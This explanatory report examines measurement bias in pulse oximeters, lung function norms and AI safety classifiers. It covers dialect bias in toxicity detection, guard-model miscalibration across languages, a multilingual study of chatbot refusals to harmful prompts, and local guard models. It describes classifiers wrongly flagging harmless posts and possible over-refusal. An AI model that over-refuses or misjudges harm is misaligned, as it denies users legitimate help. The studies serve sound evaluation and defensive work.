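The FDA recommended testing oximeters on people with a range of skin tones in 2013, but did not require it. Sleep Review, a trade publication, reports that researchers led by a team at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's summaries of the oximeters it had cleared. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. A summary might omit a test the company ran, but many companies appear to have ignored the advice.

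In January 2025 FDA proposed much more demanding tests in its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Manufacturers would test each new device on at least 150 healthy adults and collect at least 3,000 readings paired with arterial blood results. At least a quarter of the participants would come from each of three skin-tone groups, and testers would assess skin tone with both a colour chart and an instrument. According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard requires only ten people and has no skin-tone requirement. Healthcare Dive reports that FDA also wants manufacturers to test devices already on the market, and plans to publish a list of those labelled as working equally well across skin tones.

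The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA made finishing it a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. FDA publishes second-tier documents only if it has the resources. Even the final version would be a recommendation that companies would not have to follow.

To pass, a device would need an overall error below 3 points. This measure, called A_RMS, combines average error and scatter:

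A_RMS = √(average error² + scatter²)

A_RMS is a poor way to detect bias. A device with no average error and a scatter of 2.5 points has an A_RMS of 2.5. If it reads 1.5 points too high for one group, its A_RMS for that group rises only to 2.9, which still passes. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in A_RMS across skin tones, even though the rates of missed low oxygen differed so much. Companies still advertise the figure. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an A_RMS of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" for a new Philips sensor. This is a good overall result, but readings for light and dark skin could still differ by a point or more.

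FDA therefore proposes a separate limit on bias. The difference in average error between skin tones would have to be less than 1.5 percentage points when true saturation is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. Martin and colleagues object that 1.5 points is about as large as the worst difference they found, and that differences of this size led to many more missed cases in people with darker skin. They suggest that a stricter limit may be needed. The proposed limit is somewhat stricter than it looks, because a company would have to show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is below it, so a device with a true difference of 1.4 points would usually fail the 1.5-point limit.

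Blood samples can show how large the difference is, but not how much of it patients should have to accept. A stricter limit would prevent more missed cases but might raise the price of oximeters or take cheap ones off the market, leaving some people without one at home. FDA has to weigh these effects, much as WHO had to decide how large a height difference between its six sites it could ignore.

Even the independent measure requires a choice between two definitions of saturation. Functional saturation is the share of usable haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, while fractional saturation is the share of all haemoglobin. Pologe and colleagues give the example of a patient with carbon monoxide attached to half of their haemoglobin and oxygen to the other half. The patient is extremely ill, with a fractional saturation of 50% but a functional saturation of 100%. In healthy people the two figures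 typically differ by less than 3 percentage points. This difference can be larger than the skin-tone bias, but it causes no disagreement as long as everyone says which definition they are using.

### The same breath compared with two norms

In spirometry, a patient takes a deep breath and blows into a tube as hard and as long as possible. The machine records the total volume (the forced vital capacity, or FVC) and the volume in the first second (FEV1). Software compares both with the values expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Doctors usually call a result abnormal if it is below the 5th percentile for healthy people, which is 1.645 standard deviations (SD) below the average.

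For about a decade, many laboratories also took race into account. In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international network, published equations based on 74,187 people in 33 countries who reported no smoking and no respiratory symptoms. In these data, Black people had lower lung function on average than White people of the same age, height and sex, so GLI gave them a lower norm. If a Black patient and a White patient, otherwise alike, blew the same volume, the Black patient would get the better result. Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023) trace the practice to the 1850s in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*. Writers at that time cited such measurements as evidence of fundamental differences between races.

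In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, recommended a single equation for everyone, GLI Global. Statisticians fitted it without race, using the same 74,187 people as the race-specific equations. They gave more weight to people from groups with few participants so that the larger groups wouldn't dominate. Race still affects the norm through these weights, and Moffett and colleagues call the equation race-neutral but not race-blind. GLI Global is sometimes confused with an older GLI equation, for patients whose race was recorded as "other", which is an average of the race-specific equations.

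They applied both sets of equations to the records of 2,722 Black and 5,709 White patients at one US medical centre.

| Effect of switching to GLI Global | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in FEV1 result | −0.43 SD | +0.38 SD |
| Lung problem classed as more severe | 22.8% | 0.2% |
| Lung problem classed as less severe | 0.3% | 19.3% |
| Restriction (abnormally small lung volumes), before and after | 26.8% → 37.5% | 22.6% → 18.0% |

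None of these patients were retested. The researchers estimate that the switch would add almost a million cases of restriction among Black Americans if the Black patients in the study are typical of those who should be tested.

The rate of obstruction, the narrowing of the airways seen in asthma and smokers' lung disease, hardly changed in either group. Doctors diagnose obstruction from the ratio of FEV1 to FVC. The race-specific equations lowered the norms for both volumes by similar amounts, so the expected ratio stayed nearly the same whichever reference population was used.

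### Do race-specific norms predict illness better?

One way to choose between race-specific and race-neutral norms is to compare how well they predict illness. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which race-specific equations were no better at predicting later illness or complications after surgery. It also cites studies that linked low lung function to a similar risk of death in different racial groups. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Russell, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the single race-neutral equation predicted breathlessness, walking distance, quality of life and death at least as well as race-specific equations did.

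This is fairly strong evidence against the race-specific norms. If healthy Black people simply had smaller lungs, a Black patient with an FEV1 of 2 litres should be in better health than a White patient of the same age, height and sex with the same result. The studies don't show such an advantage. The advantage could still exist but be hidden in the figures if Black Americans die earlier for other reasons, such as poverty or worse medical care.

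Vyas and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of disease. They reasoned that if patients newly classed as abnormal are ill, their lungs should get worse faster than healthy lungs do. They followed 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, 988 of them Black, who had taken the test at least twice between 1997 and 2020. Among the Black patients, 110 had an FEV1 that was normal by the race-specific equation but abnormal by the single one. Their FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year, compared with 1.89% in Black patients who were abnormal by both equations and 1.59% in those who were normal by both.

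The researchers concluded that the new classifications are accurate, but the results are too uncertain to support this. The 95% confidence interval for the 110 patients runs from 0.64% to 3.47% a year, which easily includes the rates for both other groups. The FVC results count against the conclusion, because patients newly classified as abnormal on that measure declined at about the same rate as those who stayed normal. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died before they could be tested again, and they call their findings preliminary.

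### The case for separate norms

Supporters of population-specific equations can point out that the Black participants GLI measured had lower lung function on average, even though they didn't smoke and reported no symptoms. If switching to the single norm shifts healthy people's results as much as it shifted patients' results in Moffett's study, about 11% of healthy Black people and about 2% of healthy White people would fall below the cut-off, instead of the intended 5%. Some of the healthy Black people with "abnormal" results would have needless scans or lose a job.

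The difference could also have a harmless cause. People of the same height can have longer or shorter trunks, and so more or less room for their lungs. If average body proportions differ between populations, an equation based on standing height will overestimate normal lung function for some people and underestimate it for others. Measuring the trunk might then be better than recording race, for the same reason that measuring skin tone is better than recording race when testing an oximeter.

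White patients could be worse off too. In the Massachusetts study, 15% of them went from abnormal to normal on FEV1 or FVC, and some doctors worry that this could hide early disease. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. White patients whose FEV1 was reclassified as normal lost 1.82% a year, close to the 1.97% among those who were normal by both equations and less than the 2.45% among those who were abnormal by both. These differences weren't statistically significant either.

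The case for separate norms is weak because it assumes that the reference participants were healthy. GLI's participants had no smoking history and no symptoms, but they may still have breathed polluted air, been poorly nourished as children or done dangerous work. WHO at least tried to exclude children whose surroundings had held back their growth. If such conditions reduced the lung function of the Black participants, a separate norm makes the damage look natural, as the Tsimane growth chart did with the effects of disease. Moffett and colleagues, who regard race as a social category, attribute the difference in lung function to racism and its effects. Their own study can't show this, since it compared classifications and didn't look for causes.

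The racial categories are also very broad. The Black patients in the study by Russell and colleagues, at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, included African and Caribbean immigrants as well as people whose families had lived in the United States for generations. If populations differ in healthy lung size, a single norm for all these people would fit some of them badly.

GLI Global doesn't solve the problem of defining health, because it is based on the same participants as the earlier GLI equation. If hardship reduced some participants' lung function, it also lowered the new norm, which now applies to everyone. In the terms used for growth charts, both GLI equations are references, but doctors use them as standards.

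### Who counts as healthy?

Whether a lung function result counts as abnormal depends heavily on whose data set the norm. Russell and colleagues reanalysed the tests of 7,877 patients at the Atlanta hospital, 89% of them Black, with the equations that the professional societies now recommend. The share of Black patients with an abnormal FEV1 rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, while the share of White patients fell from 48.0% to 38.0%.

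Results changed far more for total lung capacity, the volume of air in the lungs after the deepest possible breath. The share of Black patients with an abnormal result rose from 6.7% to 40.8% under the new norm. Three things had changed at once. The hospital's old norm for men dated from 1964 and came from supposedly healthy people, many of whom used tobacco. The hospital also lowered the old norm by 12% for Black patients. The new norm has no such adjustment, but it comes entirely from White people because GLI has not published a race-neutral equation for lung capacity.

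The smokers in the old sample probably explain part of the increase, since abnormal results also rose among White patients, from 12.7% to 17.8%. Most of the remaining increase among Black patients presumably comes from removing the 12% adjustment. Some of these patients may have had lung disease that the old norm hid, and others may be healthy people now being compared with the wrong group. Russell and colleagues say they can't tell from their figures whether the hospital will now detect disease better.

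A norm based only on White people is not race-neutral, even if the software ignores the patient's race. It could be the right choice if the White participants had grown up in better conditions and everyone's lungs would develop similarly in those conditions. But someone would have to make that argument and find evidence for it, as WHO tried to do for children's height.

### What the result is for

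Lung function results affect many decisions besides diagnosis. Moffett and colleagues mention drug treatment, referral for a lung transplant and the fitting of valves in damaged lungs. Vyas and colleagues add access to specialists, surgery, insurance and jobs. A worse result can help or harm the same patient. It could bring a transplant referral sooner, but it could also lead a surgeon to decide that an operation is too dangerous. It could cause a worker to fail a medical examination for a job, or make it easier for them to get support for lung damage caused by dust at a previous one. Moffett and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out exactly how interpretations of the test affect medical decisions and employment.

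Much of the conflict comes from using one norm for questions that need different comparisons. A surgeon wants to know how patients with similar lung function have fared after the operation, rather than what is normal. An employer needs to know whether an applicant can breathe well enough to do the work safely, so the demands of the job are a better guide than the average for any race. Compensation depends on how much lung function a worker has lost, and the best comparison is the worker's own test from before the exposure, if there is one. It becomes important to know what healthy people like the patient can do only when a doctor is looking for disease in someone with no earlier test, and the evidence is weakest in this case.

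If laser oximeters matched arterial blood measurements in everyone, they would need no correction for skin tone, and doctors would only have to decide how low a patient's oxygen can fall before they act. A perfect spirometer would not help settle the argument about race, because no blood sample or other independent measure can show how large a person's lungs ought to be. Looking for disease in other ways and following patients for years should rule out some bad norms, but researchers would still have to decide which people count as healthy, and whether a norm should describe the lungs people have or those they could have had in better conditions.

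Patients and doctors at least need to know when the norm has changed. Someone tested in Atlanta before and after the switch could go from normal to abnormal without losing any lung function, and a doctor might mistake this for a new illness. The laboratory now warns doctors in its reports that recent changes in the reference ranges may affect interpretation.

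## Do safety classifiers misread new populations or disagree with them?

A safety classifier can flag a harmless post for two reasons. It may misread the post, for example by treating a friendly greeting as an insult. Or it may read the post correctly but apply a definition of harm that the writer's community doesn't share, as when a joke about a religious leader breaks the operator's rules but bothers nobody who reads it. In that case, the disagreement is between the community and the people who wrote the definition. Misreading resembles a pulse oximeter's error on dark skin, while disagreement over the definition resembles the argument over lung function norms.

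An operator has good reason to fix a misreading, because it is a mistake under the operator's own rules. In a disagreement, however, the classifier has applied those rules correctly. Either way, users complain that the system keeps removing harmless posts.

### Annotators who don't speak the dialect

The best-known evidence of misreading concerns African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reported that Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless. The second score is a misreading if the rule forbids abuse, but flagging that sentence would be correct on a children's site that forbids swearing.

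The error came largely from the training labels. Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets often used to train classifiers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. Crowdworkers had labelled the tweets without knowing anything about the writers. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection or "abusive" in the second.

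Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same pattern. The first misclassified 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. The second misclassified 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

These false positive rates may understate the problem. A flag counts as a false positive only if the crowdworkers called the tweet harmless, so if they also misread a harmless tweet as harmful, the flag counts as correct. A score correction fitted to their labels would not fix these errors.

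Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on 56 million other tweets. The classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive about twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. This is weaker evidence of bias because these tweets had no labels to check the results against. In a footnote, they say they assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect, and that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms about swearing.

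They then tested whether annotators would label the tweets differently if they knew more about the writers. Separate groups of crowdworkers labelled the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the writer's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| Question | Text only | Told the dialect | Told to consider race |
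|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only group were statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. The most likely explanation is that workers who knew a tweet's dialect understood it better. But some may have understood the tweets no better and instead judged Black writers more leniently, or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues also raise. Three quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment had no panel of dialect speakers to show which labels were right. It shows that the original labels were unreliable, but not how much of the problem was due to misreading.

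Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), more recent work shows that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from the text used to train language models. Later models are therefore trained on less of the dialect, which probably makes further misreading more likely. *Dialect vs Demographics* also cites a study that found reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, to be about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect.

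### Too much confidence in other languages

An operator could tolerate some misreading if the classifier were less confident in those cases, because human reviewers could then check them. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that the models' confidence often didn't match their accuracy. The best guard model for users' prompts had an average calibration error of 14.4 percentage points, and the best one for chatbots' responses had 11.4. Llama-Guard's error was 9.0 points on one set of prompts and 68.1 on another.

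Newer guard models are better calibrated on average, but Lek and colleagues found in 2026 that some of the most accurate ones still made too many mistakes with more than 90% confidence. A reviewer who sees only low-confidence cases will miss these mistakes.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison across languages in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models that give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. The tests covered 14 languages and many subjects besides safety, with each language compared with English on the same items. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8 points.

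Suppose a system acts on a model's answers only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, set so that 95% of those answers are correct in English. With the same threshold, only 90% were correct in Tamil, so the share of errors doubled. The gap between the drop in accuracy and the drop in confidence was even larger on safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by only 1.3. It was largest on safety tasks in Swahili, where accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence by only about 3.

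Much of the loss in Tamil must come from misreading. All eight models built on the language model Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Every model was tested on the same questions and answer key, so a clash between Tamil values and the answer key can't explain why one family did so much worse. Qwen3.8 was also weak in Tamil before anyone trained it to make decisions.

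The toxicity results are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai on the human-translated part of *RTP-LX*, a collection of toxic prompts and responses. According to a poster by Microsoft's de Wynter, native speakers adapted the texts to their languages and labelled them. The Swahili labels are therefore judgments by Swahili speakers, and a model can disagree with them because it misreads the text or because it applies a different standard of toxicity. Even in English, the models agreed with the labels only 57% of the time.

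Du and colleagues also found that the models could sort texts by topic almost as well in other languages as in English. So the models usually identified a text's subject, but they may still have missed the tone or the one word that made it toxic.

Labelled local examples help with calibration. With 500 labelled items per language, temperature scaling cut the average calibration error from 4.1 to 2.9 points. A new threshold fitted to 500 Tamil items brought accuracy back to almost 95%. But at that threshold the system could act on only about 60% of the models' answers, compared with 86% in English, partly because the models were worse at distinguishing their right answers from wrong ones in Tamil.

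Operators can easily miss the problem if they test a classifier on machine-translated English examples. Du and colleagues gave the models two translations of the same items, one by a person and one by an AI model. The models did better on the AI translations in all 23 comparisons, probably because those stay closer to the English wording. Users don't write translated English, so a classifier that passes such a test may still misread them.

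Some developers try to prevent misreading during training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers generated harmful prompts and harmless ones that use the same vocabulary, such as a violent phrase used as a business metaphor. Nearly half of the 1.26 million training examples are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. The generated prompts cover 46 languages, which should make the classifier less dependent on individual words. But the labels in every language follow the developers' own list of harms, so this training can't resolve a disagreement about what belongs on the list.

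### Borrowing a method from exams

Average accuracy doesn't show which messages cause the trouble. Exam designers use a method called differential item functioning for a similar problem. Suppose two groups of pupils are equally good at maths, but one does much worse on a question about baseball scores. The question probably also tests knowledge of baseball. To find such questions, statisticians compare pupils of equal ability from the two groups, since a difference in pass rates alone could reflect a real difference in skill.

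Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied this method to chatbots in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* The "pupils" were 61 model configurations, many of them the same model with different randomness settings. The "exam" was 315 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, each in ten languages. A model passed if it responded safely, usually by refusing. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, and another AI model graded the roughly 1.9 million responses.

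The study measures chatbots' refusals, not the verdicts of separate safety classifiers. A chatbot may understand a request and still answer it because its developers trained it to be more willing. The study's results therefore aren't error rates for classifiers, but an operator could use the same method on a classifier by counting flags instead of refusals.

The statistical model gives the logit of a safe response:

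logit = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

- θ (theta) is how safe the chatbot is in general, and δ (delta) is how much safer or less safe it is in this language.
- β (beta) is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is how much harder all prompts are in this language.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language, which is the differential item functioning.
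- α (alpha) is how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0.5. The English logit is then 1.5, which means an 82% chance of a safe response. If δ is still zero in Swahili but γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.8, the logit falls to 0.5 and the chance to 62%. Most of that fall comes from something specific to this prompt in Swahili, rather than from Swahili in general.

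The responses alone can't show how to divide such a fall between γ and τ. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the whole language may be harder for the chatbots, or each prompt may have its own problem. Exam designers handle this by choosing anchor items, questions they assume work the same way for every group. Zhang and colleagues first set aside prompts that nearly all configurations passed or nearly all failed. From the rest, they chose the 40 that behaved most alike in English and the other languages, and kept τ close to zero for those. For the other 275, the model also pulls τ towards zero unless the responses provide strong evidence against it.

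The researchers chose the anchors because they behaved alike, so the anchors are not an independent measure, as a blood sample would be. A problem that affects all prompts about equally will therefore look like a property of the language. A large τ shows only that a prompt is unusual compared with the anchors.

Prompts with a large extra difficulty (τ) were most common in the languages with the least training text. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts had a τ larger than the language's overall effect. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

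Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though it did matter in some extreme cases. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 translated prompts and rated 40 as poor or unintelligible. Six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme τ, including one that turned a phrase about car theft into one about warming up a car.

The native speakers also looked at 30 prompts with extreme values of τ despite perfect translations. They saw a cultural or conceptual gap in 12 of them. Some of these prompts mentioned foreign institutions or used American slurs, which a chatbot might fail to understand in another language. In five, the meaning was the same but the request came across differently, for example because it sounded less threatening. Misreading and disagreement can therefore both produce a large τ. An operator could use τ to decide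 which messages to show local reviewers, but would still need to ask them what was wrong.

The direction of the language effect also varied between models. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only seemed safer in other languages because it misunderstood the prompts, and found signs of confusion in only 2.2% of its apparently safe responses.

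This is a good reason not to assume that a safety system becomes more lenient outside English, but it doesn't show that Grok has better judgment in Bengali. The prompts were supposed to be harmful, so a chatbot that refused more of everything in Bengali would look safer on this test even if it also refused harmless requests. The test itself may also include harmless requests, because an AI model that reviewed the English prompts rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless.

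### Raters who understand and still disagree

To measure disagreement about harm, researchers need people from different places to judge the same items, and some information about each person. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) went through 1,062 records and found only eight suitable datasets, which contain ratings of social media posts, chatbot conversations and AI-generated images.

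They assigned the raters to cultural zones, groups of countries with similar histories and similar answers to the World Values Survey. The zones don't always match geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the "Latin America" zone.

They then used multilevel regression, a method that estimates several sources of variation at once. The basic version treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + this rater's strictness + this item's harmfulness + a remainder

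Adding the raters' cultural zone improved predictions of their ratings in six of the eight datasets, even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. A disagreement between an Indian and an American panel may therefore persist even if both have the same mix of ages and genders.

Across eight datasets, cultural zone explained an average of only 4.6% of the variance in raters' strictness that remained after accounting for demographics. The average falls to 2.7% without one dataset, where the figure was 18.5%. Raters in that dataset judged different images in different countries, so the images may explain part of its higher figure. People in the same zone differ from each other far more than the zones do, so a handful of local raters is a poor guide to what a country thinks.

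Two groups can be equally strict on average but disagree completely about blasphemy, so Saakyan and colleagues also looked at individual items. They divided countries into four quadrants, according to whether people hold more traditional or more secular values and whether they prioritize survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. In one case, all five raters from a traditional quadrant objected to a post attacking the Roman Catholic Church, while none of the eight from a secular quadrant did.

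In most of the datasets, about 10% of the items were culturally sensitive. If all the raters had come from other quadrants, they would probably have labeled these items "safe", and a classifier trained on those labels would have learned to let them through.

The 10% figure depends on the probability threshold the researchers chose. It includes every item with a better than even chance of fitting the description, and it falls to about 3% at a threshold of 70%. A quadrant needed only three raters to be counted, so by their formula an item would qualify if two of three raters in one quadrant called it unsafe and none of three did in the only other quadrant with enough raters. Most items had many more raters than that, but some of the 10% is probably due to random variation.

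The definition of a culturally sensitive item also favors the strictest group, because it leaves out items that one quadrant considers harmless and the others consider unsafe. Those items matter to people who complain about wrongful blocking. More than half of the culturally sensitive items were considered unsafe only by the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant. If an operator added raters from that quadrant and blocked whatever any quadrant considered unsafe, its classifier would become stricter for everyone.

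Some of these differences may come from raters misreading the posts. Someone who doesn't know a slang word may call a friendly post unsafe, and the regression would count this as an effect of culture. Saakyan and colleagues studied how people's ratings differed, but the ratings don't show what people thought the posts meant.

Using AI models to simulate raters from each quadrant would be much cheaper than recruiting people. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four small models, two of which they trained for the task. On the one dataset with ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not reliably beat a program that always answered "unsafe". A trained model was somewhat useful for finding items on which the quadrants might disagree, so that people could review those first. The strongest models available in late 2026 might do better, but an operator would still need real local ratings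 to find out.

### Asking local raters twice

An operator can separate errors from disagreements by asking local raters two questions about the same posts. Suppose a classifier has flagged 1,000 posts from a new population.

| Stage | Question for local raters | Posts cleared | Posts still harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does this post break the original definition? | 300 | 700 |
| 2 | In your own judgment, is this post harmful? | 120 more | 580 |

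The 300 posts cleared in the first stage are errors. The operator can correct the scores or retrain the classifier without changing any rule. The other 120 are disagreements with the rule, because local raters accept that these posts break it but don't think they do any harm. As with a threshold, more labelling would not settle whether the rule should change.

An operator that asked only the second question would count 420 mistakes, but more than a quarter of them would not be mistakes under its own rules. If it then corrected the scores on that basis, these posts would average 0.58 instead of the 0.70 that is right under the original definition, and the operator would have changed its policy while appearing to fix a technical fault.

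The first stage works only if the raters have detailed instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish "prescriptive" labelling, in which raters apply a written rule, from "descriptive" labelling, in which they use their own judgment. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people and measured agreement within each group on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.20 among people who used their own judgment about what was hateful, 0.15 among those who had only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those with detailed guidelines. Raters who have only one or two sentences of policy are therefore likely to give their own opinions in both stages, and many disagreements will look like errors.

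Even long guidelines have gaps, so the operator could let raters mark posts that the guidelines don't settle. If raters marked 60 of the 300 cleared posts, the other 240 would be clear errors, and someone would still have to finish writing the rule for the 60.

The wording of the questions can also create a false disagreement. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether a comment or picture had certain features and others whether it broke a rule that banned exactly those features. People were less likely to report a broken rule than to report the features. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for comments but between 15 and 20 for pictures of meals and dogs. If the first stage asks whether a post contains an insult and the second asks whether it is acceptable, raters may clear more posts in the second stage even if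 they accept the rule.

The operator can check for this by giving both questions to raters from the original population, with explanations of any slang. Suppose these raters clear 80 of the same 700 posts in the second stage. Then most of the 120 disagreements are not specific to the new population, because many people in the original population don't share the operator's definition either. An exception for the new population alone would be hard to justify for those posts.

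The test also covers only posts that the classifier flagged. To find harmful posts that it missed, the operator would have to put a sample of unflagged posts through the same two stages. Local raters might recognise a coded threat in the first stage, and in the second they might object to an insult to their religion that the original definition allows.

The two stages are hardest to separate when the definition refers to people's reactions, such as a rule against posts that are "offensive to the community". Perspective API's definition of toxicity mentions comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, uses much the same definition for tests in many languages. Under such a rule, a local rater who says that nobody in the community would mind a post is applying the original definition, not rejecting it, so most of the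 120 disagreements could count as errors.

The operator could treat this as a factual question and survey community members about their reactions. But it would first have to decide who belongs to the community and how many of them a post must offend to count as offensive. In the text-only group of Sap's experiment, annotators said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, but only 26.9% offended the annotators themselves. A rule against anything that might offend anyone would cover far more posts than a rule against what offends most people, and raters can't choose between those rules for the operator by labelling posts.

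## What do locally built safety classifiers change?

Several teams have built safety classifiers for one country or region, and these agree much better with local labels. They improve partly because they interpret text more accurately and partly because they apply different rules about what counts as unsafe. Developers rarely report the two effects separately, but their descriptions of how they collected and labelled their data show roughly how much each contributes.

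### Taiwan: from 21 wrongful flags to one

TWGuard comes from the laboratories of Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telecommunications company. Chu and colleagues took prompts from two public collections, one of conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and one of posts on the Gossiping board of PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. Their dataset has 18,134 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe. Nearly half of the unsafe prompts are artificial. An uncensored language model rewrote harmless prompts to make them harmful, and annotators kept the rewrites that met the definition of unsafe.

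The team then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, which means that they continued its training on 16,267 of these prompts. They tested the result on 665 others, 133 harmful and 532 harmless. Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

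A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. The counts in this table follow from the published rates.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts missed (of 133) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 532) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 14 | 0.676 |
| TWGuard | 8 | 1 | 0.965 |
| TWGuard, if half the training prompts are harmful | 5 | 5 | 0.962 |
| The same, without artificial prompts | 3 | 9 | 0.956 |

TWGuard kept Llama Guard's harm categories, so the fall in missed prompts from 58 to 8 comes mostly from understanding the prompts better. About 69% of the prompts that Llama Guard missed were in a style typical of Taiwanese forums, in which a casual question carries an insult. One was a question about how many years it would take for gay people to die out, now that they can marry. Llama Guard's categories include hate, so it missed this prompt because it misunderstood the question.

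Another missed prompt is harder to classify. The writer asked how to have sex with a girl, using a crude Taiwanese Hokkien word spelled with similar-sounding Chinese characters. Chu and colleagues attribute the miss to the spelling, but a classifier that correctly interpreted every word might still have labeled the question vulgar rather than harmful.

The drop in false positives has much more to do with the rule. TWGuard's strongest competitor, Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrongly flagged 21 of the 532 harmless prompts at its strict setting. TWGuard flagged one, a reduction that Chu and colleagues report as 94.9%. If it had flagged three, the reduction would have been 86%. Of Qwen3Guard's 21 false positives, 18 were about politics.

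Qwen3Guard may have interpreted those prompts correctly. Its middle category, "controversial", counts as unsafe in the strict setting and safe in the loose one. Switching to the loose setting would have removed about two thirds of its false positives without any Taiwanese data, though it would also have lowered its F1. Flagging the political prompts counts as an error only because the annotators chose not to block topics that are merely sensitive. That choice of norm is sensible for a democracy where people routinely discuss politics.

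The last two rows of the table show the effect of another choice, the share of harmful prompts in the training data. Raising that share made the classifier more likely to flag prompts, as Elkan's theorem predicts. TWGuard wrongly flags four fewer prompts than the version trained on half harmful prompts, but misses three more harmful ones. Chu and colleagues prefer this trade-off, partly because in the company's experience false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs.

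Some misreading may also remain in the labels. To save work, the team first scored everything with Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, and annotators read only the 2,939 prompts that this screening selected. At least 89% of the prompts labelled safe were therefore never read by a Taiwanese annotator. If both services missed a local insult, TWGuard was trained to treat it as harmless, and the test would have counted it as harmless too. Annotators also dropped 420 of the 2,009 forum posts they read, because they were unsure or the posts didn't fit the criteria. These were probably among the hardest cases, so TWGuard is likely to make more mistakes in real use than it did in the test.

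A small team at a telecommunications company decided which political talk a Taiwanese guard model should let through. The team acknowledges that its data may not cover the full range of harmful language in Taiwan and that wider community participation could help.

### FanarGuard: one score for harm, another for culture

Most guard models mix any cultural norms into a single verdict. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) tried to score them separately. Their model, built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, reads a user's prompt together with a chatbot's answer, in Arabic or English. It gives the answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for how well it fits Arab cultural norms. For example, an answer that calls frog meat a delicacy is harmless but conflicts with dietary rules in many Arab societies. Whoever deploys the model sets a threshold for each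 score.

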